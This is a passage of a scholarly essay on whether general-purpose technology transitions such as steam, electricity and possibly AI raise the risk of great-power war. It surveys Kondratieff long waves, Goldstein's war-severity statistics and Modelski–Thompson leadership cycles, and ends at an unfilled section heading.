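# Do general-purpose technology transitions raise the risk of great-power war?

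## What counts as a technology transition and as a great-power war

A great-power war is one in which at least one of the strongest states of the day fights on each side. The largest, including the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, remade the international order. Scholars have long looked for a pattern in the timing of these wars, and several have linked it to technology. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff popularised the idea that prices and growth move in waves of about fifty years, and he noticed that wars tended to cluster in the rising half of each wave. The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson later described a cycle of roughly a century in which one state rises to leadership through new industries, declines, and gives way to another through a great war. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, does not rely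 on a cycle and holds that the danger is greatest when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. If any of these theories is right, artificial intelligence, which many people compare with electricity, could also raise the risk of such a war.

The evidence is limited to a few cases. By the narrowest count, only two or three technologies have transformed whole economies since the Industrial Revolution, and scholars count between three and ten wars of the largest kind since 1494. They also disagree about dates. Modelski treats 1913–46, which spans both world wars, as the rising phase of a Kondratieff wave. Terence Hopkins and Immanuel Wallerstein, who study capitalism as a single world system, treat nearly the same years as a falling phase. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a survey of these schools, points out that the two datings diverge after 1914. The choice of dating therefore determines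 whether the Second World War, at least, fits a theory that ties great wars to upswings.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 paper. Such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) uses nearly the same criteria. Its examples include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet, but also the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, which are not machines.

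A technology transition is the period of decades in which a general-purpose technology spreads through the leading economies. This diffusion can come long after the invention. The first electric dynamo practical for industry appeared in the 1870s. But electric motors supplied less than five percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, and their share did not reach 55 percent until 1919, according to *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021). The First World War therefore came after the electrical transition if we date the transition by its inventions, but in the middle of it if we date it by use.

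Historians and political scientists often write instead about leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries that are supposed to pull the pioneering economy ahead of its rivals. The standard case is cotton textiles, which made Britain rich in the late eighteenth century. Cotton was not a general-purpose technology, because a better spinning machine improved the making of thread but did little for a mine or a foundry. Steam was both a leading sector and a general-purpose technology. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, list "railroads, steam" between cotton and steel in their table of leading sectors. Steam also had the range of uses that the definition of a general-purpose technology requires. Engines pumped water out of Cornish tin mines before engineers put them on rails, as Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) recount in *Economic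 Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*. A country profits from a leading sector by being first and keeping the market to itself for a while, but with a general-purpose technology, according to Ding, it matters more how widely the country uses it.

Electricity undisputedly passes all three tests. Nuclear weapons are a purely military innovation and fail them. A warhead has one use, no other industry adopts it, and nuclear weapons changed what states could do to one another within a few years, without first changing which state was richest. Civil technologies can also transform armed forces. *Engines of Power* (2021) calls such changes "general-purpose military transformations" and applies the term to electricity and AI.

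A Kondratieff wave, by contrast, is a pattern in economic statistics, which some writers explain by clusters of new technology. The pattern is clearest in prices, and Goldstein concludes in *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave* that the price peaks are largely inflation caused by big wars. It would therefore be a mistake to use price waves as a stand-in for technology transitions and then report that wars coincide with them.

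The number of general-purpose technologies depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Some scholars recognise only the steam engine, electrification and, more contentiously, information technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, argue for a much longer list that includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. They replace the three traits with six, one of which is that the technology has no close substitutes. Cave and colleagues reject that condition and offer a good counter-example. In the 1930s gas companies competed hard with the electricity industry for the household market, yet everyone still counts electricity as a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues concede that the category has blurred edges. The computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by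 1990, but no single date in between marks the change.

Both the short and the long list of general-purpose technologies make it hard to test whether transitions raise the risk of war. The short list leaves three transitions, and the most recent, computing, has brought no war on the scale of the First World War. The long list supplies more cases, but some general-purpose technology is then always spreading, so every war and every long peace falls within a transition and the test is nearly worthless.

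### Great powers and their largest wars

The historian A. J. P. Taylor's test of a great power was its "strength for war". Political scientists usually add that the state must have interests across the whole international system and act on them, which rules out a strong state that stays at home. Levy's *Theories of General War* (1985) gives a dated list that many others have used. It includes France and England from 1495, the Ottoman Empire until 1699, Sweden from 1617 to 1721, Russia from 1721, Prussia and then Germany from 1740, the United States from 1898, Japan from 1905 to 1945 and China from 1949. Rasler and Thompson focus on reach across the oceans, so their "global powers" must have at least a tenth of the world's naval strength and operate beyond their own neighbourhood. Unlike Levy's list, theirs includes Portugal, counts the United States from 1816 and leaves out the Ottomans,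 Sweden and China.

The count of wars depends on these entry dates. Levy finds 64 wars between great powers over five centuries. His later survey, *War and Peace* (2002), adds that they have become much rarer, with three in the twentieth century and "arguably none" since 1945. The "arguably" is needed because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s. If China was a great power from 1949, that was a great-power war, as the Finnish scholar Raimo Väyrynen counts it. Otherwise, the longest peace among the great powers in five hundred years began in 1945.

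A hegemonic war is a great-power war that decides which state leads the international system. Such wars are also called global, general, systemic or world wars, and Levy treats the names as interchangeable. Writers agree less on how to identify one. Raymond Aron judged by the extent of the fighting and the size of the stakes, and he counted the First World War but not the Second. Rasler and Thompson count only conflicts that lead to a new concentration of economic and military leadership. Their definition makes the wars easy to pick out in hindsight, but it assumes part of the theory, because it excludes any war that fails to produce a leader.

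Levy prefers to judge a war by what it could have led to. A war qualifies if victory could have made one side the new leading power or at least brought down the old one, if roughly half the great powers or more took part, and if battle deaths were high relative to Europe's population. Of the 64 great-power wars, 22 were deadly enough, and ten of those also meet the other two conditions. The ten include the War of the Austrian Succession and the Seven Years' War, two mid-eighteenth-century wars that most other lists omit.

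The lists from Rasler and Thompson and from Wallerstein matter most for theories of long cycles, and they part ways early.

| Dates | Rasler and Thompson: war and resulting leader | Wallerstein: war and resulting leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1494–1516 | Italian and Indian Ocean Wars; Portugal | not counted |
| 1580–1608 | Dutch–Spanish Wars; Netherlands | not counted |
| 1618–1648 | not counted | Thirty Years' War; Netherlands |
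| 1688–1713 | Wars of the Grand Alliance; Britain | not counted |
| 1792–1815 | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars; Britain | same war; Britain |
| 1914–1945 | both world wars, as one; United States | same wars, as one; United States |

Wallerstein counts three world wars, while Rasler and Thompson count five global wars, and their main disagreement is over the Thirty Years' War. Wallerstein defines a world war as a very destructive land war that draws in almost all the major military powers. The Thirty Years' War, which devastated central Europe, fits that definition as well as any war does. Rasler and Thompson leave it out because they look for a contest over sea power and long-distance trade, which they think the Dutch had won by 1608. Levy finds the omission hard to defend, because the Thirty Years' War lasted longer than the Dutch–Spanish fighting they do include and killed about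 ten times as many people. He also objects that most lists combine the two world wars, which were two decades apart, but none combines the Dutch–Spanish fighting with the Thirty Years' War, which began only nine years after the truce of 1609.

The two lists disagree about the centuries before steam, so the disagreement matters less for a question about technology than one might expect. For the industrial age they agree on two wars, or three if the world wars are counted separately, as Levy does. Two or three cases are too few to support strong statistical conclusions.

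### Three claims and one argument

People who connect technology with war often confuse three claims. They may mean that transitions make great-power wars more frequent, that transitions make wars more severe (deadlier in battle), or only that transitions tend to come before the big wars.

Levy reports that over five centuries great-power wars became steadily rarer while their death tolls rose. Technology advanced through the industrial age as these wars became fewer but deadlier, so its apparent relationship with war depends on whether we measure frequency or severity. Neither trend shows that technology was the cause, since populations, armies and state revenues also grew.

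The claim about order in time is the weakest and the easiest to satisfy. Steam power spread through the leading economies during the nineteenth century, and the next hegemonic war began in 1914, ninety-nine years after the last one had ended. One can say that steam "preceded" that war. One can equally say that it preceded the long peace before it. To get from sequence to risk, a theory has to give a mechanism, and the most common mechanism runs through the balance of power. It has three premises:

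1. Technology transitions change the relative power of states.
2. Changes in relative power make great-power war likelier.
3. Both of these links would hold for a transition to advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically and militarily important work.

Historians mostly agree on Premise 1. Paul Kennedy, the Yale historian whom Ding quotes, argues that uneven growth and technological change shift the economic balance between states, which gradually changes the political and military balance. Premise 2 is the core of power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely as the challenger overtakes the leader. Either the challenger fights to get benefits that match its new strength, or the leader fights while it still can. Levy doubts that a shift in power is ever enough to cause war without an existing quarrel.

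Premises 1 and 2 may both be true but concern different kinds of power shift. The shifts Kennedy describes are gradual, while those that would tempt a government into war are more likely to be large, quick and visible in advance. A transition could change the ranking of the powers over fifty years without giving any government a reason to fight in any one decade. Premise 3 has the same problem, and it is also unclear whether AI would spread at the pace of electricity or much faster.

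Other routes from technology to war do not depend on premise 1. The simplest is through wealth. Goldstein argues that long periods of growth fill the great powers' "war chests", which lets them fight bigger wars. On his argument, wars would get larger even if every power grew at the same rate and their relative strength did not change, so the claim is about severity. New weapons offer another route because they can make attack easier or harder compared with defence. They can also make war less likely. Rasler and Thompson think nuclear weapons may have done a good deal to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting, though they point to the close call of 1962.

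Misjudgement is a third possible route to war, since leaders who have never seen a technology used in a major war can easily misread who would win. The outbreak of war in 1914 shows how hard it is to tell this route from the one through relative power. In the traditional account, governments blundered into a war none of them wanted, but in another, Germany chose to fight because Russia was growing stronger. Whether the war counts for or against premise 2 depends on which account one accepts.

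Finally, a technology that put large numbers of people out of work could cause upheaval at home, even in a state whose rank among the powers had not changed. Economic distress can lead elites to blame outsiders to keep domestic support, a danger Levy mentions in discussing why prosperity might favour peace.

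## Kondratieff waves and the size of wars

In the 1920s Nikolai Kondratieff ran an institute in Moscow that studied business cycles in capitalist economies. Economists already knew that trade boomed and slumped every seven to eleven years. Kondratieff collected long runs of figures on prices, interest rates, wages, foreign trade and the output of coal and iron, smoothed out the short cycles with moving averages, and found longer waves. He estimated that the capitalist economies had gone through two and a half of these waves since about 1790, with upswings and downswings that each lasted two or three decades.

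According to Goldstein's *The Long Wave Debate 1*, Kondratieff observed that downswings tended to produce an unusual number of important inventions, which industry adopted on a large scale only when the next upswing began. Upswings tended to bring "the most disastrous and extensive wars and revolutions". He argued that when economies grow quickly, states compete harder for markets and raw materials, and classes fight harder at home over the proceeds. He therefore saw both war and the use of new technology as products of the wave. He traced the wave itself to investment in railways, canals and factories, which last for decades and which countries replace in bursts. Each burst uses up savings until capital becomes too expensive and the boom ends, and the slump then makes capital cheap again.

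Trotsky (1923), then one of the leaders of the Soviet state, soon objected in *The Curve of Capitalist Development*. He agreed that capitalism had long stretches of fast and slow growth but denied that they formed a cycle. He argued that the ten-year cycle arose inside the market and so recurred wherever markets existed, while the long stretches depended on outside events, namely capitalist expansion into new territory, the discovery of new resources, wars and revolutions. Since nothing makes such events happen every fifty years, nothing makes the stretches regular either. Trotsky did allow some influence in the other direction, because he thought the turn from a long boom to a long decline upset relations between classes and between states more than anything else did. But he had no data, and he called the ninety-year curve he drew to illustrate the idea arbitrary.

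Kondratieff replied that capitalism acquires new markets and resources when its own growth requires them, not by accident. The Soviet authorities arrested him in 1930, and he died a prisoner. If he was right, a long economic expansion is an early warning of a large war, but if Trotsky was right, wars at least partly cause the wave, and it cannot be used to predict them. Several Western economists of the 1930s and 1940s took Trotsky's side, apparently without knowing it. The Swede Johan Åkerman thought that explaining long waves was mostly a matter of explaining why big wars recur. The American Norman Silberling found that US prices jumped in every war the country fought, but that production did not rise and fall with them.

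### Sorting five centuries of wars

The most thorough test is in the political scientist Joshua Goldstein's 1988 book *Long Cycles*. Its chapter on war, *Data Analysis 3*, uses Levy's list of 119 wars since 1495 in which a great power fought, including the 64 great-power wars. Levy estimated the great powers' battle deaths in each war, which he and Goldstein call its severity. Goldstein took the dates of economic upswings and downswings from earlier writers, including Kondratieff, and fixed them before he looked at the wars. These dates give ten upswings and eleven downswings between 1495 and 1975.

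He assigned a war to a phase if at least 60 percent of its years fell within that phase and no more than three fell in another. Six wars were split too evenly across a boundary to qualify. The remaining great-power wars were divided almost equally, with 31 in upswings and 27 in downswings, but battle deaths differed much more between the two phases.

| Great-power wars | Upswings | Downswings | Ratio |
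|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wars, 1495–1975 | 31 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Deaths a year, each war assigned whole, 1495–1892 | 44,800 | 7,300 | 6 |
| Deaths a year, each war assigned whole, 1495–1975 | 126,600 | 5,900 | 21 |
| Deaths a year, allotted strictly by date, 1495–1892 | 45,600 | 9,600 | 4.8 |
| Deaths a year, allotted strictly by date, 1495–1975 | 110,600 | 26,000 | 4.3 |

The length of the wars does not explain the gap, since great-power wars were under way in 71 percent of upswing years and 50 percent of downswing years. Very severe wars, those that killed more than 500 people a year per million Europeans, occupied 40 percent of upswing years and only 6 percent of downswing years. Goldstein therefore argues that upswings differ from downswings in the size of their wars, by roughly a factor of ten. Of the three claims separated earlier, his result concerns the one about severity, and it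 gives almost no support to the idea that upswings make great-power wars more frequent.

Three years account for most of the fall from twenty-one to about four when deaths are counted strictly by date. The scheme ends one upswing in 1916 and starts the next in 1940, so the last two years of the First World War and the first months of the Second fall in the downswing between them. That downswing had about 900 deaths a year when Goldstein assigned each war to a single phase. Counted by date, it had 174,000 a year, not far below the 201,000 of the upswing before it. Even the strict figures are approximate, because Levy gives one total for each war and Goldstein had to spread it over the years himself.

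The match between upswings and deadlier wars is weakest before 1620, and the upswing of 1575–94 was less deadly than the downswings on either side of it. The pattern is much clearer from the Thirty Years' War onwards, with peaks in war deaths that ended in 1648, 1713, 1763, 1815, 1871 and 1918, each close to the end of an upswing. Goldstein also tested for regularity by correlating the series of war deaths with itself shifted back in time. The correlation rises again at a shift of fifty to sixty years, but depending on how he set up the test, it only just reaches, or just misses, the usual threshold for significance. The political scientists John Conybeare and Nathaniel Beck have since disputed, on statistical grounds, that such data contain a cycle.

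### The war that came too early

In nine successive waves, the worst war had come near the end of an upswing, but the Second World War came at the very beginning of one, only two decades after the last peak, when the great powers should still have been recovering. Its aftermath was also different. Long periods of slow growth had followed earlier wars of this kind, but the years after 1945 brought one of the fastest expansions on record.

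Goldstein offers an explanation for each half of the problem. The First World War ended in exhaustion without settling which state would lead, and the two rising powers withdrew, Russia into revolution and the United States into isolation. The contest therefore resumed as soon as production had recovered, a process that began around 1933. The world could afford another enormous war so soon because the circle of industrial powers had widened to include the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. The United States paid for much of the fighting and then much of the rebuilding. Goldstein concedes that this explanation is ad hoc. He adds that one exception in ten would not be bad, but because this is the most recent case, one cannot tell whether it is an oddity or the start of a new pattern.

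The exception also strongly affects the twenty-one-fold figure. The Second World War is at the wrong end of its upswing but still counts as an upswing war, and its 12.9 million great-power battle deaths make up more than two-fifths of all upswing deaths since 1495. Moving that war into the preceding downswing, which requires shifting a boundary by about six years, lowers the ratio from twenty-one to about one and a quarter. Hopkins and Wallerstein's dating would put both world wars in the downswing. Twentieth-century deaths are so large that the choice of turning points for that century largely determines the ratio. The sixfold ratio up to 1892 deserves more weight because it does not depend on which phase the world wars are assigned to.

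### Full treasuries and empty ones

In *Toward a Theory of Long Waves*, the next chapter of the book, Goldstein proposes that wars are larger after long periods of growth because of a feedback loop with delays, in which growth makes large wars possible and large wars end growth.

Decades of steady growth widen the tax base, and governments use the revenue to build up war funds, navies and armies. The link between revenue and war was most direct when rulers hired mercenaries, who stopped fighting or turned on their employer if they weren't paid. In 1596 the Spanish crown went bankrupt and its war with France wound down. Industrial states could tax and borrow far more, but their wars also became more expensive. On Goldstein's timetable, great-power wars begin to get larger about ten years after growth picks up, and their severity peaks about ten years after growth begins to slow.

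The large war then drains the economies that fought it. Output fell by more than a tenth in Germany and more than a quarter in France during the First World War, and by more than half in both during the Second. British production grew fairly steadily from 1800 to 1914, fell behind that trend over the next three decades, and after 1945 returned to roughly its old growth rate, about thirty years behind the earlier trend. The war also leaves governments in debt, and inflation and taxes cut real wages, or what workers' pay will buy.

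With their treasuries empty, governments cannot fight on the same scale, and a relatively peaceful period follows. Wages recover. Firms that can no longer earn good returns from old products look for new ones, so innovation picks up during the slow years. Growth eventually returns, completing a cycle of about fifty years.

War's drain on the economy is the better documented half of the argument. Wheeler (1980), whose work Goldstein cites, examined 44 cases of countries after wars since 1815 and found that, the Second World War aside, war had an overwhelmingly negative effect on industrial growth. Rasler and Thompson found a more limited effect. In their data, ordinary wars between states had no significant effect on growth, but the wars they class as global did in eight of thirteen country-by-country tests. The United States, however, came out of the Second World War richer, because it fought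 abroad, won, and saw its competitors ruined. Losers can also recover quickly, as West Germany and Japan did, an effect that Organski and Jacek Kugler named the "phoenix factor".

The link from growth to war is harder to establish. Growth gives governments the money to fight a bigger war but no reason to start one. Goldstein finds a reason in Nazli Choucri and Robert North's theory of "lateral pressure", which holds that growing countries need more resources than they have at home, seek them abroad, and come into conflict with one another. Kondratieff held a similar view. But if growth caused more conflicts, we would expect many more wars in upswings than in downswings, and the count is only slightly higher, at 31 against 27. The war-chest argument fits that count better because it predicts that wars in upswings will be bigger but about as frequent. Since 1945, many people have believed the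 opposite, that depressions cause wars, with the 1930s in mind. Goldstein regards that decade as the exception to a rule that otherwise held for five centuries.

A version of the power transition argument plays a secondary role in the theory. A severe war leaves the winners far ahead, and the danger of war returns as the others catch up. This mechanism would also produce a fifty-year cycle, and the data on war deaths cannot distinguish it from the first.

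### Whether the war or the boom comes first

The dispute between Kondratieff and Trotsky depends on timing, where the statistics are more helpful. In *War, Inflation, and the Kondratieff Long Wave*, Thompson and Zuk (1982) used British prices from 1750 and American prices from 1816 to test whether big wars start upswings in prices, whether the end of a big war starts the downswing, and whether big wars make upswings steeper.

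Goldstein summarises Thompson and Zuk's results in *The War/Hegemony Debate 1*. Upswings tended to begin before the major wars, so wars did not start them. The end of a war may have been enough to start a downswing, but some downswings began without a war ending. The best-supported proposition was that wars accounted for a large part of the rise in prices during upswings. Without the wars, Thompson and Zuk wrote, the waves "might well have more closely resembled ripples". Only the largest wars had a detectable effect, and prices could take as long as twenty years to settle afterwards.

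Goldstein concludes that changes in war come one to five years before changes in prices. This is compatible with prices rising before wars if slow inflation is separated from fast. Prices rose mildly from 1898, then steeply from 1915, after the First World War had begun. They rose mildly again from the mid-1930s and steeply from 1940. The economic historian Walt Rostow found the same order in the early 1850s, when prices were already rising before the Crimean War. The upswing in prices therefore begins without a war, and the war causes most of the increase. Goldstein found a similar pattern using a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one variable improve a prediction of another beyond what the other's own past allows. War predicted prices from 1790 onwards, but prices did not consistently predict war. Before 1648 he found no significant relationship.

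Neither result shows whether economic growth, as distinct from rising prices, leads to war. To study this, Goldstein later built a vector autoregression, a model in which each variable's value in a given year depends on its own past values and those of the other variables. One can then test whether, for example, the past fifteen years of production help to predict this year's war deaths after allowing for everything else in the model.

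He used five series for 1764 to 1935: war deaths on a logarithmic scale, world industrial production, British wholesale prices, real wages in southern England, and a published list of innovations. He wanted to include investment but left it out because he had only figures for American building from 1830. He stopped in 1935 because he thought the extremes of the Second World War would mask everything before it. He allowed up to fifteen years for effects to appear, which is about a quarter of a wave and the longest delay in his theory.

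Production and war each significantly affected the other, but in this version it was unclear whether growth made wars larger or smaller, and war held back production for only about ten years. War also had a strong effect on prices. Innovation had no significant relationship with any other variable in the model, which Goldstein called surprising. He suggested that the data might explain it.

He dropped innovation and reran the model on the other four series, from 1750 to 1935 and with delays of up to twelve years. This time growth in production raised the severity of war, war lowered production, and war raised prices and cut real wages, all as the theory predicted. When he limited the delays to five years, the link between production and war disappeared, and war became the one variable that none of the others helped to predict. In these results, growth affects the size of wars only after more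 than five years.

This is the best evidence in the literature that prosperity comes before large wars, and it is fairly thin. With five series and fifteen delays, each equation has 75 coefficients to estimate from 157 years of data. The second version is less extreme, with 48 coefficients and 174 years, but those years contain only three complete peaks of war, in 1803–15, 1870–71 and 1914–18. In effect the model precisely describes what happened around three wars. Goldstein also excluded the Second World War, the case most likely to contradict his finding.

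### Prices, production and technology

The five-century comparison uses upswings in prices. In *Long Waves in War, Production, Prices, and Wages*, Goldstein (1987) found waves in war severity and prices since 1495, but only weaker waves in production, and those only since 1750. The production waves run about a decade ahead of the war phases, so dating the phases by production puts the industrial-age wars in different phases. The table compares Goldstein's price phases with production phases by the investment analyst Henry Wojtyla, which Goldstein reproduces as one possible dating.

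| War | Phase by prices | Phase by production |
|---|---|---|
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic, 1792–1815 | upswing, 1790–1813 | downswing, 1790–1830 |
| Crimean, 1853–56 | upswing, 1848–71 | upswing, 1830–60 |
| Franco-Prussian, 1870–71 | upswing, 1848–71 | downswing, 1860–90 |
| First World War, 1914–18 | upswing, 1893–1916 | downswing, 1910–50 |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | upswing, 1940–67 | downswing, 1910–50 |

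All five wars fall in an upswing when the phases are dated by prices, but only one does when they are dated by production. This is consistent with Goldstein, who expects war severity to peak some years after growth has slowed and thinks wars themselves slow growth. But great wars largely cause the price peaks that end the upswings, so they are bound to fall inside price upswings, and some of the sixfold ratio must come from this circularity. Growth also differs little between the production phases. On Wojtyla's figures, the leading powers grew by 2.0 percent a year in the upswing of 1830–60 and by 1.8 percent in the downswing that followed.

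Tying technology to these wars also requires a link between technology and the waves. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who named the waves after Kondratieff, proposed one in 1939. He argued that each wave had its own cluster of innovations: those of the Industrial Revolution from the 1780s, steam and steel from 1842, and electricity, chemicals and motors from 1898. These are roughly the technology transitions that a modern list would include. But the economist Simon Kuznets objected that innovations should arrive steadily, not in clusters, because entrepreneurs who have exhausted one opportunity turn to the next. According to Goldstein, Albert Rose objected in 1941 that Schumpeter's innovations reached large-scale use in the slumps that followed the great wars. If so, they can hardly have caused those wars.

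Goldstein acknowledges that his evidence on innovation is the weakest part of his work. When he used patents to measure invention, the British waves were half a cycle out of step with the American ones. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Kleinknecht, an economist of innovation cited in *Toward a Theory of Long Waves*, linked 37 of the 120 innovations on his list to rearmament, so some clusters of technology may result from war.

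There was no link between innovation and war in the model, but this is weak evidence either way. A list of innovations records when new things first appeared, whereas a general-purpose technology affects wealth and armies as it spreads. Industrial production is a closer proxy for diffusion, and it was linked to war. But production grows for many reasons, including population and trade, and the timing of electrification fits the phases badly. By Wojtyla's dates, the production upswing ended in 1910, halfway through the two decades in which electric motors took over American factories.

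A simpler reason to doubt that technology drives the pattern is that six of Goldstein's ten war cycles peaked before 1790, when steam engines had not yet changed the economy of any great power as a whole. If the pattern is real, large wars recurred for three centuries without a modern technology transition, and taxes, debt and exhaustion are enough to explain them. A transition could still contribute to the same cycle by speeding up growth and filling treasuries, and Goldstein thinks something like this happens. The literature supports a claim about how much war the great powers can afford, but it offers little on whether a new technology makes them want one.

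### The forecast for the 2020s

Goldstein's 1988 book used the wave to identify the years around the 2020s as a potential "danger zone". Some fifteen years later, in *The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989–2004*, he began by checking his forecast for the 1990s. He had expected faster growth, low inflation, rising wages and less military effort, at a time when the Reagan administration had just raised defence spending sharply. The 1990s turned out that way in the United States, the only country whose figures he checked. Because great powers were no longer fighting one another, he replaced battle deaths with the share of national income that the United States spent on its military. He regarded this as a closer measure of what he had meant all along, the economic burden of preparing for war.

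Goldstein made the rest of the forecast by continuing the same fifty-year sequence. American military spending had begun to rise in 2001, which he thought might be the start of a new upswing. Production growth would peak around 2015, and the dangerous second half of the upswing would run from then until 2030, with war possibly peaking in the late 2020s and prices around 2030. He wrote that he had "no particular reason" to expect the timing to hold exactly and offered it as a baseline. Events so far have not fit the forecast well. US inflation stayed mostly low until 2021, by which time it should have been climbing for more than a decade, and the share of American output spent on defence fell after about 2010.

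*Conflict Among Core States*, a later forecast of war among the leading industrial states, lists the Kondratieff wave first among four factors that raise the risk, and weighs them against four that lower it. This use of the idea is more cautious, because other factors can outweigh the wave.

In *Winning the War on War* (2011), Goldstein argued that armed conflict had been declining around the world and gave much of the credit to United Nations peacekeeping. That argument is hard to reconcile with a fifty-year cycle of great-power wars, but it does not strictly contradict the forecast, since a worldwide fall in the number and toll of wars is compatible with one very large war between great powers. In the earlier paper that introduced his model, he had described the prosperous years around 2000 as a "window of opportunity" in which governments might change the system that produces such wars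 before the next upswing gave them the funds to fight another.

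## Leading industries, world leadership and global war

Goldstein's war-chest argument depends on economic growth but not on any particular technology. In the theory of leadership long cycles, new industries determine which state leads the world, and their spread to other countries makes the next great war possible. George Modelski's first version, from 1978, was mainly political. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* recounts that he defined the leader as the state that kept order in world politics. Modelski and William Thompson later added an economic explanation. *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, their 1996 book, matches each period of leadership with two bursts of new industry, one before a great war and one after it.

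The theory concerns long-distance trade and the most advanced industries, which Rasler and Thompson call the global economy. It leaves out most of the world's production, so a state can lead without having the largest population, army or output.

### How a new industry leads to a war

On this account, radical innovations, which include new trade routes as well as new machines, come in clusters and appear in one economy before they spread. The economy that pioneers these leading sectors earns monopoly profits until others can compete. Thompson (1990) reports in *Long waves, technological innovation, and relative decline*, for example, that the United States was making at least 95 percent of the world's motor vehicles by 1914 and made more than half of them until 1958. Each cluster affects the economy for forty to sixty years, most strongly near the start, and the theorists identify these clusters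 with Kondratieff waves.

The pioneer spends part of its profits on forces that can operate across the oceans, to protect its own trade and attack its rivals'. Good credit also helps. Spain declared bankruptcy six times between 1557 and 1647, while the Dutch and later the British borrowed cheaply and so defeated states with larger populations.

The lead does not last. Other countries copy the new industries, and some improve on them. Their producers ask for protection from foreign competition, and governments begin to fear that rivals will shut them out of markets unless they act first. Firms in the leading economy still profit from old products and see little reason to risk developing new ones. Resources can also run out, as when maritime states ran short of sailors. If the next cluster of innovations appears elsewhere, the leader falls behind.

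Other scholars blame decline on the burdens of leadership. Robert Gilpin stressed the cost of policing the world, which leaves a leader less to invest, and Paul Kennedy stressed the commitments that a leader takes on at its peak and later cannot afford. Rasler and Thompson accept that both burdens are real but think they only worsen a decline that began with the loss of technological leadership. In their view, leaders become overcommitted because they are declining. If Gilpin or Kennedy has found the main cause, a leader could lose its position without any technology transition.

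As the lead shrinks, a strong rival may try to seize the centre of world trade or build a trading system that excludes the leader. Napoleon's Continental System, which banned European trade with Britain, and Japan's Co-Prosperity Sphere in Asia were attempts to build such a system. The leader gathers allies, and the two coalitions fight a global war. The challenger has never won one, but the old leader can still lose its place to an ally, as the Dutch did to Britain and Britain did to the United States. The winning side's leader comes out of the war with larger industries and exhausted competitors, and it can shape the rules of trade. A second surge of growth follows, during which other economies catch up.

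Modelski divides each cycle into four phases, each lasting about a generation. In agenda-setting, the old order loses support and new problems gain attention. In coalition-building, power spreads out among states and alliances form around the rivals. Global war is the third phase. *The Evolution of Global Politics* (Modelski 1995) calls it a "macrodecision" because it settles the leadership for all states, much as an election does within a country. In the last phase, the winner carries out its programme as the world power. The table sets these phases beside the sectors that *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications* (Thompson 2012) assigns to each growth surge and the coalitions that Rasler and Thompson list.

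| Leader | Agenda-setting | Coalition-building, with first growth surge | Global war and its sides | World power, with second growth surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1430–60 | 1460–94: gold from Guinea | 1494–1516: Portugal, Spain and England against France | 1516–40: Indian pepper |
| Netherlands | 1540–60 | 1560–80: Baltic and Atlantic trade | 1580–1609: Netherlands, England and France against Spain | 1609–40: trade with Asia |
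| Britain, first turn | 1640–60 | 1660–88: trade with Asia and the Americas, especially sugar | 1688–1713: Britain and the Netherlands against France | 1713–40: the same trade |
| Britain, second turn | 1740–63 | 1763–92: cotton and iron | 1792–1815: Britain and Russia against France | 1815–50: railways and steam |
| United States | 1850–73 | 1873–1914: steel, chemicals, electrical goods | 1914–45: United States, Britain, France and Russia against Germany and Japan | 1945–73: motor vehicles, aviation, electronics |
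| Not yet known | 1973–2000 | 2000–30: information industries | 2030–50 | from 2050 |

In the first three turns of leadership, the new sectors were trades and trade routes. Only the last two wars followed a surge of industrial innovation, and steam was part of the surge after the war of 1792–1815. Electricity is therefore the only technology on the short list of general-purpose technologies whose growth surge came before one of the five wars.

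Modelski and Thompson trace their waves further back, to Song China in about 930, and from there through Genoa and Venice. These early leaders also had pairs of growth surges separated by periods of conflict, but no global wars. By their account, clusters of innovation occurred for more than five centuries before a global war followed one. Some further condition must have appeared in the 1490s, and Rasler and Thompson find it in European politics.

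### The part played by European land powers

Their explanation draws on the German historian Ludwig Dehio, who described how one continental state after another tried to dominate Europe and failed. Spain, France and Germany grew by conquering their neighbours, with large armies and autocratic governments. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States depended more on long-distance trade, relied on navies and had some natural protection from invasion. The land powers wanted territory in Europe, while the sea powers wanted markets overseas. These aims came into conflict because an expanding land power usually moved into northern Italy or the Low Countries, which were rich trading regions. Success there would have given it the money and ports to challenge the leading sea power, which therefore had good reason to resist.

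Rasler and Thompson measure power on the Continent by the leading state's share of western European armies, and they find that this share tended to rise while naval power was dispersed. A weakening leader at sea encouraged ambitious states on land, which made a clash more likely. War therefore went with dispersed naval power and concentrated land power in Europe.

Geography also helps explain why the challengers lost. They kept simultaneously provoking a sea power, which blockaded them from the west, and a large land power, first the Ottoman Empire and later Russia, which fought them from the east. Each of these wars drew more outside forces into Europe, until the Americans and the Soviets divided the Continent in 1945.

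The land powers also help explain why Britain fought Germany but allied with the United States in the First World War, although both were overtaking it in the new industries. Rasler and Thompson point out that a rival looks more threatening if it pursues territorial conquest, lies nearby, has a different political system and culture, and competes in the same products. Levy offers a simpler explanation, arguing that great powers have always feared their rivals' military power more than their wealth, especially when the rivals were neighbours. In the 1690s they combined against France, which had the strongest army, rather than the Dutch, who had led in trade. If he is right, the military balance on the Continent explains who fought whom, and leading industries explain at most who came out ahead.

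### Sea power and the statistical evidence

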